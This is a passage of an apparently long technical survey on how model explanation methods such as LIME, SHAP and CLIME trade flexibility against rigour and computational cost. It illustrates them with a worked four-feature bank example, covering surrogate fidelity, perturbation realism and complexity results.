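# Trade-offs among flexibility, theoretical rigour and computational cost in model explanation methods

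## What users ask of an explanation method

Explanation methods give reasons for the outputs of a trained machine learning model. Many of the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, have too many interacting parts for a person to follow. People who rely on these models need another way to learn why, for example, a loan application was rejected. They want the flexibility to choose what is explained and in what form, the rigour of an explanation backed by a proof, and a method that doesn't take too much computation. Methods that do well on one of these usually do worse on another.

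A classifier is a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "decline". A feature is a property of an input, such as a client's age or marital status. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) defines a classifier as a function from the feature space, which contains every possible combination of feature values, to the set of classes. If the features are yes/no, each added feature doubles the size of the feature space, so four features give 16 possible inputs and forty give about a trillion. This growth accounts for much of the computation needed to explain a classifier.

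A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced after training and without changing the model. The alternative is to train a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, prefer readable models for high-stakes uses wherever possible, but accept that complex models often predict better and then need post-hoc explanation.

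*Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) describes two phases that most post-hoc methods share. The method first makes altered copies of the input, called perturbations, and runs the model on each. It then summarises the outputs in a form that a person can read. The summary is often a surrogate, which is a simple model, such as a short weighted sum, that imitates the opaque model in a chosen region. Instead of using perturbations, some methods translate the model into a logical formula and run a solver on it, a program that searches for values that make the formula true.

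### A bank model with four features

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to predict whether a client will open a savings deposit. The model receives four yes/no features:

- A: the bank has contacted the client before.
- B: the outcome of an earlier contact is on record.
- U: the client is unmarried.
- S: the client is a student.

The model outputs yes when at least two of A, B and U are true, and S has no effect. The client whose prediction needs explaining has A, B and U true and S false, so the output is yes.

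Not all 16 combinations occur among real clients. An outcome is recorded exactly when a contact took place, so A holds if and only if B does. Every student in this bank's data is unmarried, so S implies U. Both rules are simplified versions of constraints that Shrotri and colleagues use with a real dataset of bank clients. A constraint is a condition that inputs must satisfy to be considered, either because the data obey it or because the user is interested only in inputs that meet it. An input that satisfies all the constraints is admissible.

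The rule on A and B leaves two combinations, both true or both false. The rule on S and U leaves three, since it removes only the married student. Together they leave six admissible inputs. The table lists the model's output beside that of a very simple surrogate, "yes exactly when A". Each row covers two inputs, one with S true and one with S false.

| A | B | U | Model | "Yes exactly when A" | Admissible inputs in the row |
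|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | yes | 2 |
| true | true | false | yes | yes | 1 |
| true | false | true | yes | yes | 0 |
| true | false | false | no | yes | 0 |
| false | true | true | yes | no | 0 |
| false | true | false | no | no | 0 |
| false | false | true | no | no | 2 |
| false | false | false | no | no | 1 |

Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate agrees with the model over a stated set or distribution of inputs. The surrogate here disagrees with the model in two rows, which cover four of the 16 inputs, so its fidelity over the whole feature space is 0.75. Both rows describe clients who cannot exist, so its fidelity over the six admissible inputs is 1.

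Even when fidelity over real clients is 1, users cannot tell from it whether the model uses A, B or both. The surrogate "yes exactly when B" also matches the model on all six admissible inputs, because A and B never differ there. The model in fact uses both features, along with U.

### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each feature a number that measures its contribution to the model's output. For the bank's client, a sensible attribution gives S a zero, because S never affects the output.

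A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of the input's own feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. Removing any value from the set must stop it from fixing the output. Over all 16 inputs, the client has three sufficient reasons: A with B, A with U, and B with U.

A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to the input that changes the output. If each changed feature counts the same, each of the client's counterfactuals over all 16 inputs changes the output to no by switching two of A, B and U to false.

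These forms answer different questions. Someone who was denied a loan may want to know what to change, while an auditor may want to know which facts were enough to settle the decision. Even one form may have many correct answers. The number of sufficient reasons for a single decision can grow exponentially, as Darwiche and Hirth (2020) note in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, so when a user receives only one, the algorithm determines which.

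### Flexibility: models, regions and forms

First, users may want a method that works with the model they choose. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, so it works equally well on a neural network, a set of decision trees or a service that runs on someone else's computer. A white-box method needs the model's internals, often of a particular kind. Some white-box methods require a model that a logical formula can represent, and others require one with gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

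The region of inputs that an explanation covers is a separate choice. A bank employee may want perturbations that respect the rule linking A and B, or to look only at clients the bank has never contacted. A method that perturbs each feature independently allows neither, and 10 of the 16 inputs it can produce in the bank example describe impossible clients.

Users also differ in the form of explanation they need. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExplAIner* that no single notion of explanation suits every user, model or application. They propose a query language in which users specify the explanation they want, much as they would query a database. Such flexibility can make explanations hard to compute. Arenas and colleagues prove that queries in FOIL, an earlier language that treated the model as a black box, can be extremely hard to evaluate, even when the model is a decision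 tree. They also prove that FOIL cannot express a request for the sufficient reason with the fewest features.

ExplAIner adds vocabulary and restricts how queries combine it, so a computer can evaluate any fixed query with a fixed number of calls to a solver. This guarantee holds only if there is a fast test of whether every way of completing a partly specified input leads to the same output, as there is for decision trees. For a neural network or a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), Marques-Silva notes that even deciding whether any input receives a given class is hard. The language therefore gives users more choice over the form of an explanation, but its efficiency guarantee covers a narrower range of models.

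### Rigour: what exactly is proved

The word "guarantee" is of little use until someone states what it is a guarantee about. Three objects are common.

A uniform sampler of perturbations returns each solution of a formula with equal probability, so on the bank's constraints it draws each of the six admissible inputs with probability 1/6. An almost-uniform sampler keeps each probability within a stated factor of that value. With a tolerance of 0.2, the factor is 1.2, so each probability lies between 1/(6 × 1.2) and 1.2/6, or roughly between 0.14 and 0.20.

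A proof can also be about the explanation itself. "A and B are true" is a sufficient reason for the output yes because, when both are true, the model outputs yes for all four combinations of U and S. A weaker proof limits the relevance error, which is the chance that an input matching the explanation gets a different output from the one being explained. If the explanation is only "A is true", eight of the 16 inputs match it, and the model outputs no on two of them. If all inputs are equally likely, the relevance error is 0.25.

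Finally, a proof can concern how accurately an explanation's quality is measured. If fidelity is estimated from a sample, there may be a proof that the estimate lies within a chosen margin of the true value, with a chosen probability. This doesn't show that the explanation is good, since the same proof holds when the fidelity is low.

Marques-Silva objects that model-agnostic methods offer no guarantee of rigour. For example, the same explanation can fit both an approved and a declined loan application. "A is true" has this defect in the bank model, at least over all 16 inputs. The objection is sound for anyone who reads such an explanation as a proof. Querying alone cannot fix the problem, because a statement about every input requires checking every input, and any input the method skips may be an exception. With 30 features left free, that means about a billion queries.

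However, the objection does not hold for every kind of guarantee. Shrotri and colleagues prove margins of error for measured fidelity, and Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, prove limits on relevance error. Both results hold for methods that only query the model and allow a small probability of failure.

### Cost: queries, solver time and worst-case difficulty

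Most of the computation in model-agnostic methods goes to running the model. LIME, a widely used method that fits a weighted sum to perturbed versions of an input, needs about 1,000 to 10,000 of them for each input it explains, according to *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Explaining one decision for each of a bank's 100,000 clients would therefore take about 100 million to a billion model runs. That many runs would take relatively little computation with a small model but a great deal with a large language model.

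*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) measures the cost of explaining language models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. Perturbation-based post-hoc methods gave the most effective explanations but used the most tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. Asking the model to explain its own answer was cheapest but clearly less effective. Hybrids of the two came close to the post-hoc methods in effectiveness at a fraction of the cost, which suggests that much of the querying in post-hoc methods improves the explanations only slightly.

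The running time of a white-box method depends instead on its solver. How long a solver takes on a given problem is hard to predict, so researchers also study the worst case. Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. An algorithm counts as fast if its work grows no faster than a fixed power of that size ("polynomial time"). The table illustrates the four classes that matter for explanation, using the bank model over all 16 inputs. The first three questions concern the eight inputs in which A is true.

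| Class | Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP | Is there a solution? | Does the model output no for any of the eight? | Yes: when B and U are false |
| #P | How many solutions are there? | For how many of the eight does it output yes? | Six |
| PP | Are more than half of the candidates solutions? | Does it output yes for more than half of the eight? | Yes |
| NP^PP | Is there a choice that makes the count large enough? | Does fixing one of the client's feature values keep the output at yes for at least 70% of matching inputs? | Yes: fixing A gives 75% |

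NP contains the problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and checking it in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. #P and PP both concern counting. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, note that the two are about equally powerful as subroutines of another algorithm. They describe NP^PP as guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation, so each guess needs its own count.

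Finding a short explanation that holds with high probability requires searching through sets of features and checking each set by counting inputs. With forty binary features, there are 658,008 ways to choose five, and for each choice about 34 billion inputs share the five chosen values. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) prove that, for models written as logical circuits, the problem is NP^PP-complete, which means it is among the hardest in the class NP^PP. They attribute the NP part to the search and the PP part to the check. The check is easier if the user demands certainty, because a single counterexample is then enough to reject a set without counting.

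If a user can accept errors near the threshold, random sampling can replace the exact count, but finding the smallest set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation of its size.

The difficulty of answering a question also depends on the type of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares classes of model by how hard it is to answer questions about them. It finds that most of these questions are strictly easier to answer for perceptrons, which apply a threshold to a single weighted sum, than for neural networks with several layers. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that such results are a central theme in formal explainable AI, the branch of research that requires provable guarantees.

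Worst-case results can also overstate how hard a problem is in practice. Marques-Silva reports that solvers routinely decide logical formulas with millions of variables, although the problem is NP-complete. Vidal and Ferry cite speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s in solvers for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. An NP-hard explanation problem may therefore be manageable, but Koriche and colleagues place NP^PP problems well beyond modern exact solvers.

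### The claim for a modular design

In 2022 Shrotri and colleagues called balancing flexibility, rigour and computational cost an open challenge. They said LIME was fast and worked on any model, but found its theoretical foundation weak. Shapley values had a stronger foundation in fixed axioms, but their sums took so much computation that users had to accept approximations or give up model-agnostic access. Daniel Deutch and Nave Frost had earlier let users state constraints, but only as linear inequalities and only for some models.

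Their own proposal, CLIME, separates constraints, sampling and fitting, and they presented this modular design as a way to meet all three demands at once. That requires a guarantee about one part to still hold when another part changes. Some guarantees do, such as that of a uniform sampler, which still draws uniformly when the user replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. But uniform sampling does not ensure that the tree summarises the model well, or reduce the number of times the model has to run. The method also has to solve the user's constraints before it can draw any samples.

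## LIME: a fast explanation of any model, with no guarantee

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME explains a single output by fitting a small surrogate to the model's behaviour around the corresponding input. It sets no limit on how far the surrogate may depart from the model.

### The algorithm

LIME has five steps:

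1. It describes the input in yes/no features that a person can understand. In a text, each feature marks whether a word is present. In an image, each marks whether a superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels) is visible or greyed out. In a table of numbers, the default software splits each column into four ranges that hold equal shares of the data, and a feature marks whether a value lies in the same range as the explained input's value.
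2. It makes perturbations by changing these features at random. The software for tables picks a range for each column independently, so it ignores any link between columns.
3. It runs the model on each perturbation and records the output, usually the probability of a class.
4. It gives each perturbation a weight that shrinks with distance from the explained input.
5. It fits a weighted sum of a few features to the recorded outputs. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

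Formally, LIME searches a class of simple models for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, L measures how badly g imitates f near the explained input, and Ω penalises complexity. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues use

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

The sum runs over the perturbations z, each in the form the model receives, and z′ is the same perturbation in yes/no features. D(x, z) is the distance of z from the explained input x, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Ω is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. Finding the best g under this limit takes too much computation, so LIME first picks K features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

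Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 perturbations. Explaining the Inception neural network's classification of an image took about ten minutes.

No theory fixes the sampling distribution, the kernel width or the number of perturbations, so people choose them by rule of thumb. The default width for tabular data, for example, gives even the most distant perturbations considerable influence on an explanation that is supposed to be local. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the weight of a perturbation that differs in k of d features as exp(−k/(2ν²)), with a default width ν of √(0.75d). A perturbation that differs in every feature then has a weight of 0.51, however many features there are. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad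 and Shah, 2026) gives the standard width as 0.75√d, which would lower that weight only to 0.41.

### LIME on the bank model

To apply LIME to the bank's client, code "yes" and "true" as +1 and "no" and "false" as −1. Suppose that all 16 inputs have equal weight and the surrogate may use all four features. The best weight for a feature is then the average of its value times the model's output. A matches the output on 12 inputs and differs on four, so its weight is (12 − 4)/16 = 1/2. B and U get the same weight by symmetry. S matches the output on eight inputs and differs on eight, so its weight is 0. The surrogate is

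g = (A + B + U)/2

For the client, g is 1.5, while the model outputs 1. If outputs of −1 and 1 stood for probabilities of 0 and 1, g would give the client a 125% chance of opening a deposit. The surrogate is off by 0.5 on every input, since it gives ±1.5 when A, B and U all agree and ±0.5 when they don't. But its sign is always right, so its fidelity would be 1 if the user read only the class from it. Unlike some later methods, LIME does not force the surrogate to match the model at the explained input.

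The ten inputs that describe impossible clients affect the explanation. When A and B agree, as they do for every real client, the output equals A regardless of U. U decides the output only on the eight inputs where A and B differ, so its entire weight of 1/2 comes from impossible clients. This is acceptable to someone who wants to know what the model computes, because the model does use U, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what separates the bank's real clients. That person would need a method such as CLIME, which samples only admissible inputs.

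The kernel width also affects the weights of A, B and U. With the default width of √(0.75d), each changed feature multiplies a perturbation's weight by 0.85, and the three feature weights fall only from 0.500 to 0.497. If each change instead multiplied the perturbation's weight by 0.1, the feature weights would fall to 0.17. As the kernel narrows further, they approach zero, because no single change alters this client's output.

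### What LIME converges to

If LIME draws enough perturbations, its weights settle around fixed values. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg calculated these values for a slightly simplified LIME and a linear model. Each feature's weight is proportional to the model's partial derivative, which measures how fast the output changes with that feature, so features that the model ignores get a weight of zero.

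However, the constant of proportionality varies between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, where both features matter equally, LIME's weights were about 11.4 and −4.1. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the weight of x₂ became zero. They also proved that the surrogate's error at the explained input generally does not shrink to zero, even with unlimited perturbations.

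Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, covers the default software and any model with bounded outputs, except that it leaves out a small regression penalty. When the kernel is wide, the weight of a feature approaches

p/(p − 1) × (average output with the feature in the explained input's range − average output overall)

where p is the number of ranges per feature. The same formula gives the weight of A in the bank model. There p is 2, and with outputs coded 1 and 0 the weight is 2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 1/2.

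Garreau and von Luxburg's general result implies that small changes to the model change the explanation only slightly, and that features the model doesn't use get zero weight. But it also implies that two inputs whose features fall in the same ranges receive the same explanation even if the model treats them differently, and that the sign of a weight can flip as the kernel width changes. In one experiment with a linear model, using five ranges per feature instead of four pushed every weight close to zero.

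The theorem also gives a sufficient number of perturbations, but it is far too large to use. For four features, the default ranges and width, outputs between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it is about 3 × 10¹⁷. The software draws 5,000. In the paper's experiments, the weights clustered around the predicted values with 5,000 perturbations. The bound is therefore very pessimistic, but only the experiments, not the proof, support using 5,000.

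Similar results exist for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) derives a formula for the limiting weights of words. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) shows that for smooth models, the weight of a superpixel resembles a sum over its pixels of integrated gradients, a white-box attribution.

These theorems describe what LIME computes, but a user may still object that it computes the wrong thing. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that uses only features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and only features 3 and 4 when it is positive. They argue that features 3 and 4 should get no credit for an input where feature 6 is negative. LIME gives them some credit, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact, because its perturbations can make feature 6 positive.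 The objection is strongest when the kernel is wide, as it is by default.

### Instability between runs

Users normally see the result of a single run, but another run can give a different answer. Researchers often measure how much two runs agree with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) reports an index below 0.4 for LIME explanations of an image produced with different random seeds and 16,384 perturbations per run.

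They trace the problem to the weights LIME gives to perturbations. For images, the default kernel width is 0.25, and in their formula each hidden superpixel multiplies a perturbation's weight by e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. LIME hides each superpixel with probability 1/2, so in an image with 20 superpixels only about one perturbation in 50,000 hides fewer than two. Nearly all perturbations therefore have almost no weight. A penalty on large coefficients then dominates the fit, which pushes every coefficient towards zero and leaves the ranking of superpixels largely to chance.

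This cause is much weaker for tabular data, where the default kernel is wide, but the explanations still vary. Chugh and colleagues compared LIME's top five features across repeated runs on four such datasets and found average Jaccard indices between 0.65 and 0.77. Two lists of five that share four features have an index of 0.67, so a typical pair of runs disagreed on about one feature in five.

### How realistic the perturbations are

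The bank model has an unusually high share of impossible inputs for its size, but real data can have an even higher share. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, uses the term "probability leakage" for the probability that a sampler produces an input that violates stated constraints. Independent sampling on the bank model has a probability leakage of 10/16, or 0.625.

Burger measured leakage on the Adult dataset of US census records, using five numerical features: age, education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. The constraints ruled out negative ages, gains and losses, and required weekly hours to be between 0 and 168. Three samplers each drew 5,000 perturbations per record for 250 records. The first added independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every feature, and 72.9% of its perturbations broke a constraint. The second added Gaussian noise with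 the same correlations as the data, and 73.2% of its perturbations broke a constraint. The third redrew whole records from the 150 nearest real ones and broke no constraints.

Capital gain and capital loss are enough to explain the high rates. If a person has neither, independent noise makes each value negative with probability 1/2. Both stay at or above zero with probability 1/4, so these two features alone make 75% of the perturbations impossible. Preserving correlations doesn't help, because a Gaussian distribution has no lower limit.

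Correlated noise does produce fewer combinations that are possible but rare. In a breast cancer dataset, the mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei have a correlation of about 0.998. Independent noise put 66.4% of perturbations of these two features in sparsely populated regions, compared with 11.7% for correlated noise. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, the two rates were almost equal.

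Burger tested LIME's own sampler in a separate experiment, since neither Gaussian sampler in the census test was LIME's. The experiment used a random forest of 100 trees and six Adult features, of which only age and working hours were numerical. For each of 250 records, Burger used LIME's regression to fit a surrogate to 1,500 perturbations from each of six sources. The reference source resampled whole records from the 150 nearest, and others shuffled some or all columns of that sample to break the links between features. An anomaly detector flagged perturbations that lay unusually far from real records. The table gives four of the six results.

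| Source of perturbations | Squared error on nearby real records | Top feature differs from reference | Flagged as anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby records (reference) | 0.0064 | – | 4.2% |
| Nearby records, drawn again | 0.0064 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Nearby records, all columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 90.0% | 35.9% |

Only 0.2% of LIME's perturbations broke a physical constraint, because capital gains and losses were no longer features. Yet the detector flagged 35.9% of all the perturbations, compared with 10.1% of real records outside its training data. A sampler can therefore almost always satisfy the stated constraints and still produce many unlikely records.

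Burger cautions that the comparison does not isolate one cause. LIME's sampler treats features independently, but it also differs from the others in the spread of its perturbations and the population it imitates. Shuffling the columns removes links between features while keeping the spread, and it changed the top feature in only 20.4% of cases, so independence alone probably explains a small part of the 90%. The reference is also not a correct answer, and the error comparison favours it because the test used nearby real records, which the reference surrogate learned from.

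The surrogates from the shuffled samples approximated the model about as well as the reference did, but often ranked a different feature first. As with the bank's real clients, a surrogate's high fidelity doesn't establish which features matter.

### Error near the explained input

A good average fit can also hide a poor fit at the input the user asked about. Burger tested this with a neural network trained on two interlocking crescents of points. For 50 inputs close to the network's decision boundary, where its output switches from one class to the other, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate (a weighted sum converted to a probability) to 3,000 Gaussian perturbations and measured the error on another 4,500.

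The mean squared error was 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 of the explained input, and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. The overall error was lower because only 4.3% of the test points were within 0.3, while 78.3% were at a distance of 0.7 or more, where the fit was much better.

To put such errors in proportion, Burger defines a skill score:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared error)/(squared error of a reference predictor)

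The reference is a constant prediction, the network's average output over the perturbations used to fit the surrogate. A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the network, 0 means it does no better than the reference, and a negative skill means it does worse. The average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 near the explained input. On the bank model, a constant prediction of 0 has a squared error of 1 and LIME's surrogate has 0.25, so the skill is 0.75.

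The crescent surrogates did not use LIME's distance weights, which would have given nearby points more influence. The experiment is therefore better evidence against trusting average fidelity than against LIME itself. Measuring the error close to the input as well would remedy this, and it needs only more queries.

### Repairs to the sampler

Most variants of LIME keep the weighted sum and change how they draw perturbations. GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, builds the distance weights into the sampling, so it draws nearby perturbations more often and counts all of them equally. It converges to the same explanation as LIME. The number of samples they prove sufficient grows exponentially with the number of features for LIME, but only as the fifth power of that number, up to a logarithmic factor, for GLIME. Both are upper bounds, so LIME may need fewer. In tests on images, GLIME gave stable explanations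 with 200 to 400 samples, while LIME's Jaccard index was still about 0.4 with over 2,000.

GLIME mainly reduces computation, and it adds flexibility because users can choose the sampling distribution. However, stability at a very narrow width may not be very informative. With GLIME's formula and a width of 0.25, the sampler hides any given superpixel about once in nine million draws, so nearly every "perturbation" is the original image. The stability gain also doesn't reliably extend to tables. Chugh and colleagues found GLIME less stable than LIME on all four of their tabular datasets.

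Their own method, EAGLE, is designed to be rigorous while using less computation. It starts with 10 perturbations, then repeatedly generates 1,000 candidates and queries the model on the 10 expected to most reduce uncertainty about the weights. A candidate scores highly if it is close to the explained input and tests a combination of features that earlier queries have covered poorly. With 500 queries, EAGLE was the most stable of nine methods on three of the four tabular datasets. On the Adult data, its Jaccard index was 0.82, compared with 0.67 for LIME.

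Chugh and colleagues also prove that the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows only linearly with the number of features, provided the queries cover all directions well enough. The proof assumes that the model's output is a weighted sum plus random noise. The bank model breaks this assumption because its gap of 0.5 from the best weighted sum is fixed by the input, so more sampling does not average it out. The guarantee therefore applies to the estimated weights only where a linear surrogate is already appropriate.

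*ABLE*, by Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), aims to fit the decision boundary more closely. It takes random points near the input, pushes each just across the boundary with an adversarial attack (a search for a minimal change that alters the output), and then pushes it back. It trains the surrogate on the resulting pairs, each of which has one point on either side of the boundary.

Across 18 combinations of dataset and neural network, the best variant of ABLE had an average R² of 0.91, against 0.50 for LIME. R² here measures how much better an explanation predicts the model's outputs on the test points than their average does. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on its own neighbourhood, and ABLE's was small. Three of the four variants also need the model's gradients, so they are not model-agnostic. The fourth had an average R² of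 0.83 and took about 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

Other samplers use real data to make perturbations more plausible, which helps users who want to explain a model's behaviour on realistic inputs. CALIME infers causal links between features from a reference dataset, which a user with only query access to the model may not have. It also took over 50 seconds per explanation when Khadka and colleagues tested it as a baseline. S-LIME keeps random sampling but uses a statistical test to decide how many perturbations a stable explanation needs. This gives the number of samples a firmer basis but, as Tan and colleagues note, substantially increases computing time.

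### Repairs to the surrogate

Better sampling cannot fix a surrogate that is too simple. BayesLIME keeps the weighted sum but reports an interval of plausible values for each weight, so users can see how much uncertainty sampling leaves. This adds some rigour, although narrow intervals could still reassure users when the sum fits badly. Tilia replaces the sum with a shallow decision tree, which can exactly express rules such as "at least two of A, B and U".

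Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a surrogate that starts as an ordinary decision tree. Training then softens its sharp splits into gradual ones and adjusts them all together. They report consistently higher fidelity than with LIME's usual surrogates on several tabular datasets, and list heavier computation as the limitation. Both kinds of tree give users more choice over the form of the explanation, but neither has a proved limit on its error, and a tree with many gradual splits is harder to read than a list of weights.

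## Shapley values: fixed axioms and expensive sums

LIME's users have to choose a kernel width and a sampling distribution by rule of thumb. Shapley values replace the kernel with weights that follow from a short list of axioms. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP, a widely used explanation method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies them by treating the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

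### The formula and its axioms

SHAP needs a value function v, which gives a number to every set T of features. The number v(T) stands for the model's output when only the features in T are known. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × (v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T))

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out i. Equivalently, suppose someone reveals the features one at a time in random order. Then φᵢ is the average change in v at the moment when feature i appears.

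*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that no other attribution satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- Symmetry: two features that always change v by the same amount get the same value.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values under the two.

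Efficiency rules out overshoots like the one under LIME that gave the bank's client a 125% chance of opening a deposit. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the model's output for the client is 1 and its average output over all 16 inputs is 1/2. If v(no features) is set to that average, the four Shapley values must sum to 1/2.

### Filling in the absent features

A model needs a complete input, so the definition of v has to specify what replaces the features outside T. The axioms do not determine this replacement, and the choice changes the explanation.

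Suppose a fair coin decides each absent feature of the bank's client. With none of A, B and U known, the average output is 1/2. It rises to 3/4 when one of them is known to be true and to 1 when two are. If the features are revealed in random order, A adds 1/4 when it comes first or second among the three and nothing when it comes third, so its average contribution is 1/6. B and U also get 1/6, and S gets 0.

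Now suppose values for the absent features are drawn only from admissible inputs that match the known ones. A and B always agree in those inputs, so knowing either one determines the output and raises v from 1/2 to 1. Whichever comes first gets the full increase of 1/2, so each gets 1/4 on average. U and S get 0. The table adds two other common choices.

| Source of the absent features | A | B | U | S |
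|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed baseline client with all four features false | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Independent fair draws | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A random admissible client, whatever the known features are | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/18 | 0 |
| A random admissible client who matches the known features | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Every row satisfies the axioms for its own v, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one row over another. The first three rows use marginal, or interventional, value functions, which ignore the known features when filling in the absent ones. They produce impossible clients, such as one with A true and B false, even in the third row, where each replacement comes from a possible client. The fourth row uses a conditional, or observational, value function. It is the only one that satisfies the rules on A, B, U and S, and a user would apply constraints through it.

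Respecting the constraints makes the values harder to interpret. A conditional value function depends only on the model's outputs on admissible inputs, so the model "yes exactly when A" would get the same four values as the bank's model. B would therefore receive 1/4 even though that model never uses B. A marginal value function is therefore suited to studying the model, and a conditional one to studying real clients.

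For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ, the marginal Shapley value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's average. The conditional value is the same only if the features are independent. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), the decision-tree algorithm TreeSHAP uses a conditional value function, whereas the sampling versions of SHAP usually use a marginal one. The two methods can therefore give different values for the same tree, even without sampling error.

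### The cost of exact values

The formula uses v for all 2ⁿ sets of features, so each added feature doubles the number of values to compute. Each v(T) may also be an average over many model runs. Some models have enough structure to avoid evaluating every set, but others provably do not under standard assumptions.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) that when features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial factor. Efficiency shows that the Shapley values are at least as hard to compute, since subtracting their sum from the model's output for the client gives the expected output.

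For the other direction, let p be the probability that a feature takes the client's value. Replace each p by (p + z)/(1 + z), for some z above zero, and multiply the model's new expected output by (1 + z)ⁿ. The result equals

v₀ + v₁z + … + vₙzⁿ

where vₖ is the sum of v over all sets of k features. Repeating this for n + 1 values of z gives enough equations to find every vₖ. Doing so with a feature fixed each way then gives its Shapley value. In the bank model without S, z = 1 raises each probability from 1/2 to 3/4 and the expected output to 27/32. Multiplying by 8 gives 6.75, which is indeed the sum of v over all eight sets.

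This equivalence makes exact values tractable for linear regression, decision trees and forests that average their trees' outputs. Computing them is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every counting problem in #P, for neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activations and for logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum to get a probability. A user who explains the weighted sum instead of the probability can use the easy linear formula, so tractability can depend as much on the choice of output as on the choice of model.

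Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, gave a direct polynomial-time algorithm for a large class of logical circuits that includes decision trees. They also studied models written as a list of conditions, any one of which is enough for a yes, such as the bank model's "A and B, or A and U, or B and U". For long lists, computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard. Under widely believed assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a chosen percentage of the true value, which is surprising because such an algorithm does exist for estimating the number of inputs that get a yes. Deciding which of two features has the higher score, as a ranking requires, is also intractable.

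Shapley values are even harder to compute with conditional value functions. Van den Broeck and colleagues considered naive Bayes distributions, in which all features are independent once one particular feature is known. For these distributions, the computation is NP-hard even if the model just outputs the value of that one feature. It is #P-hard when the distribution is a list of data records, although averaging a model's output over such a list takes a single pass. They conclude that the problem TreeSHAP is meant to solve is also #P-hard.

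Constraints similarly make other explanations harder to compute. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) analysed models paired with a detector that filters out unrealistic inputs. They proved that, for a broad family of explanations, the difficulty of explaining the detector dominates the difficulty of explaining the pair. The bank's two rules make a very simple detector, but a detector for realistic photographs may be a large neural network.

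### Exact values for larger classes of model

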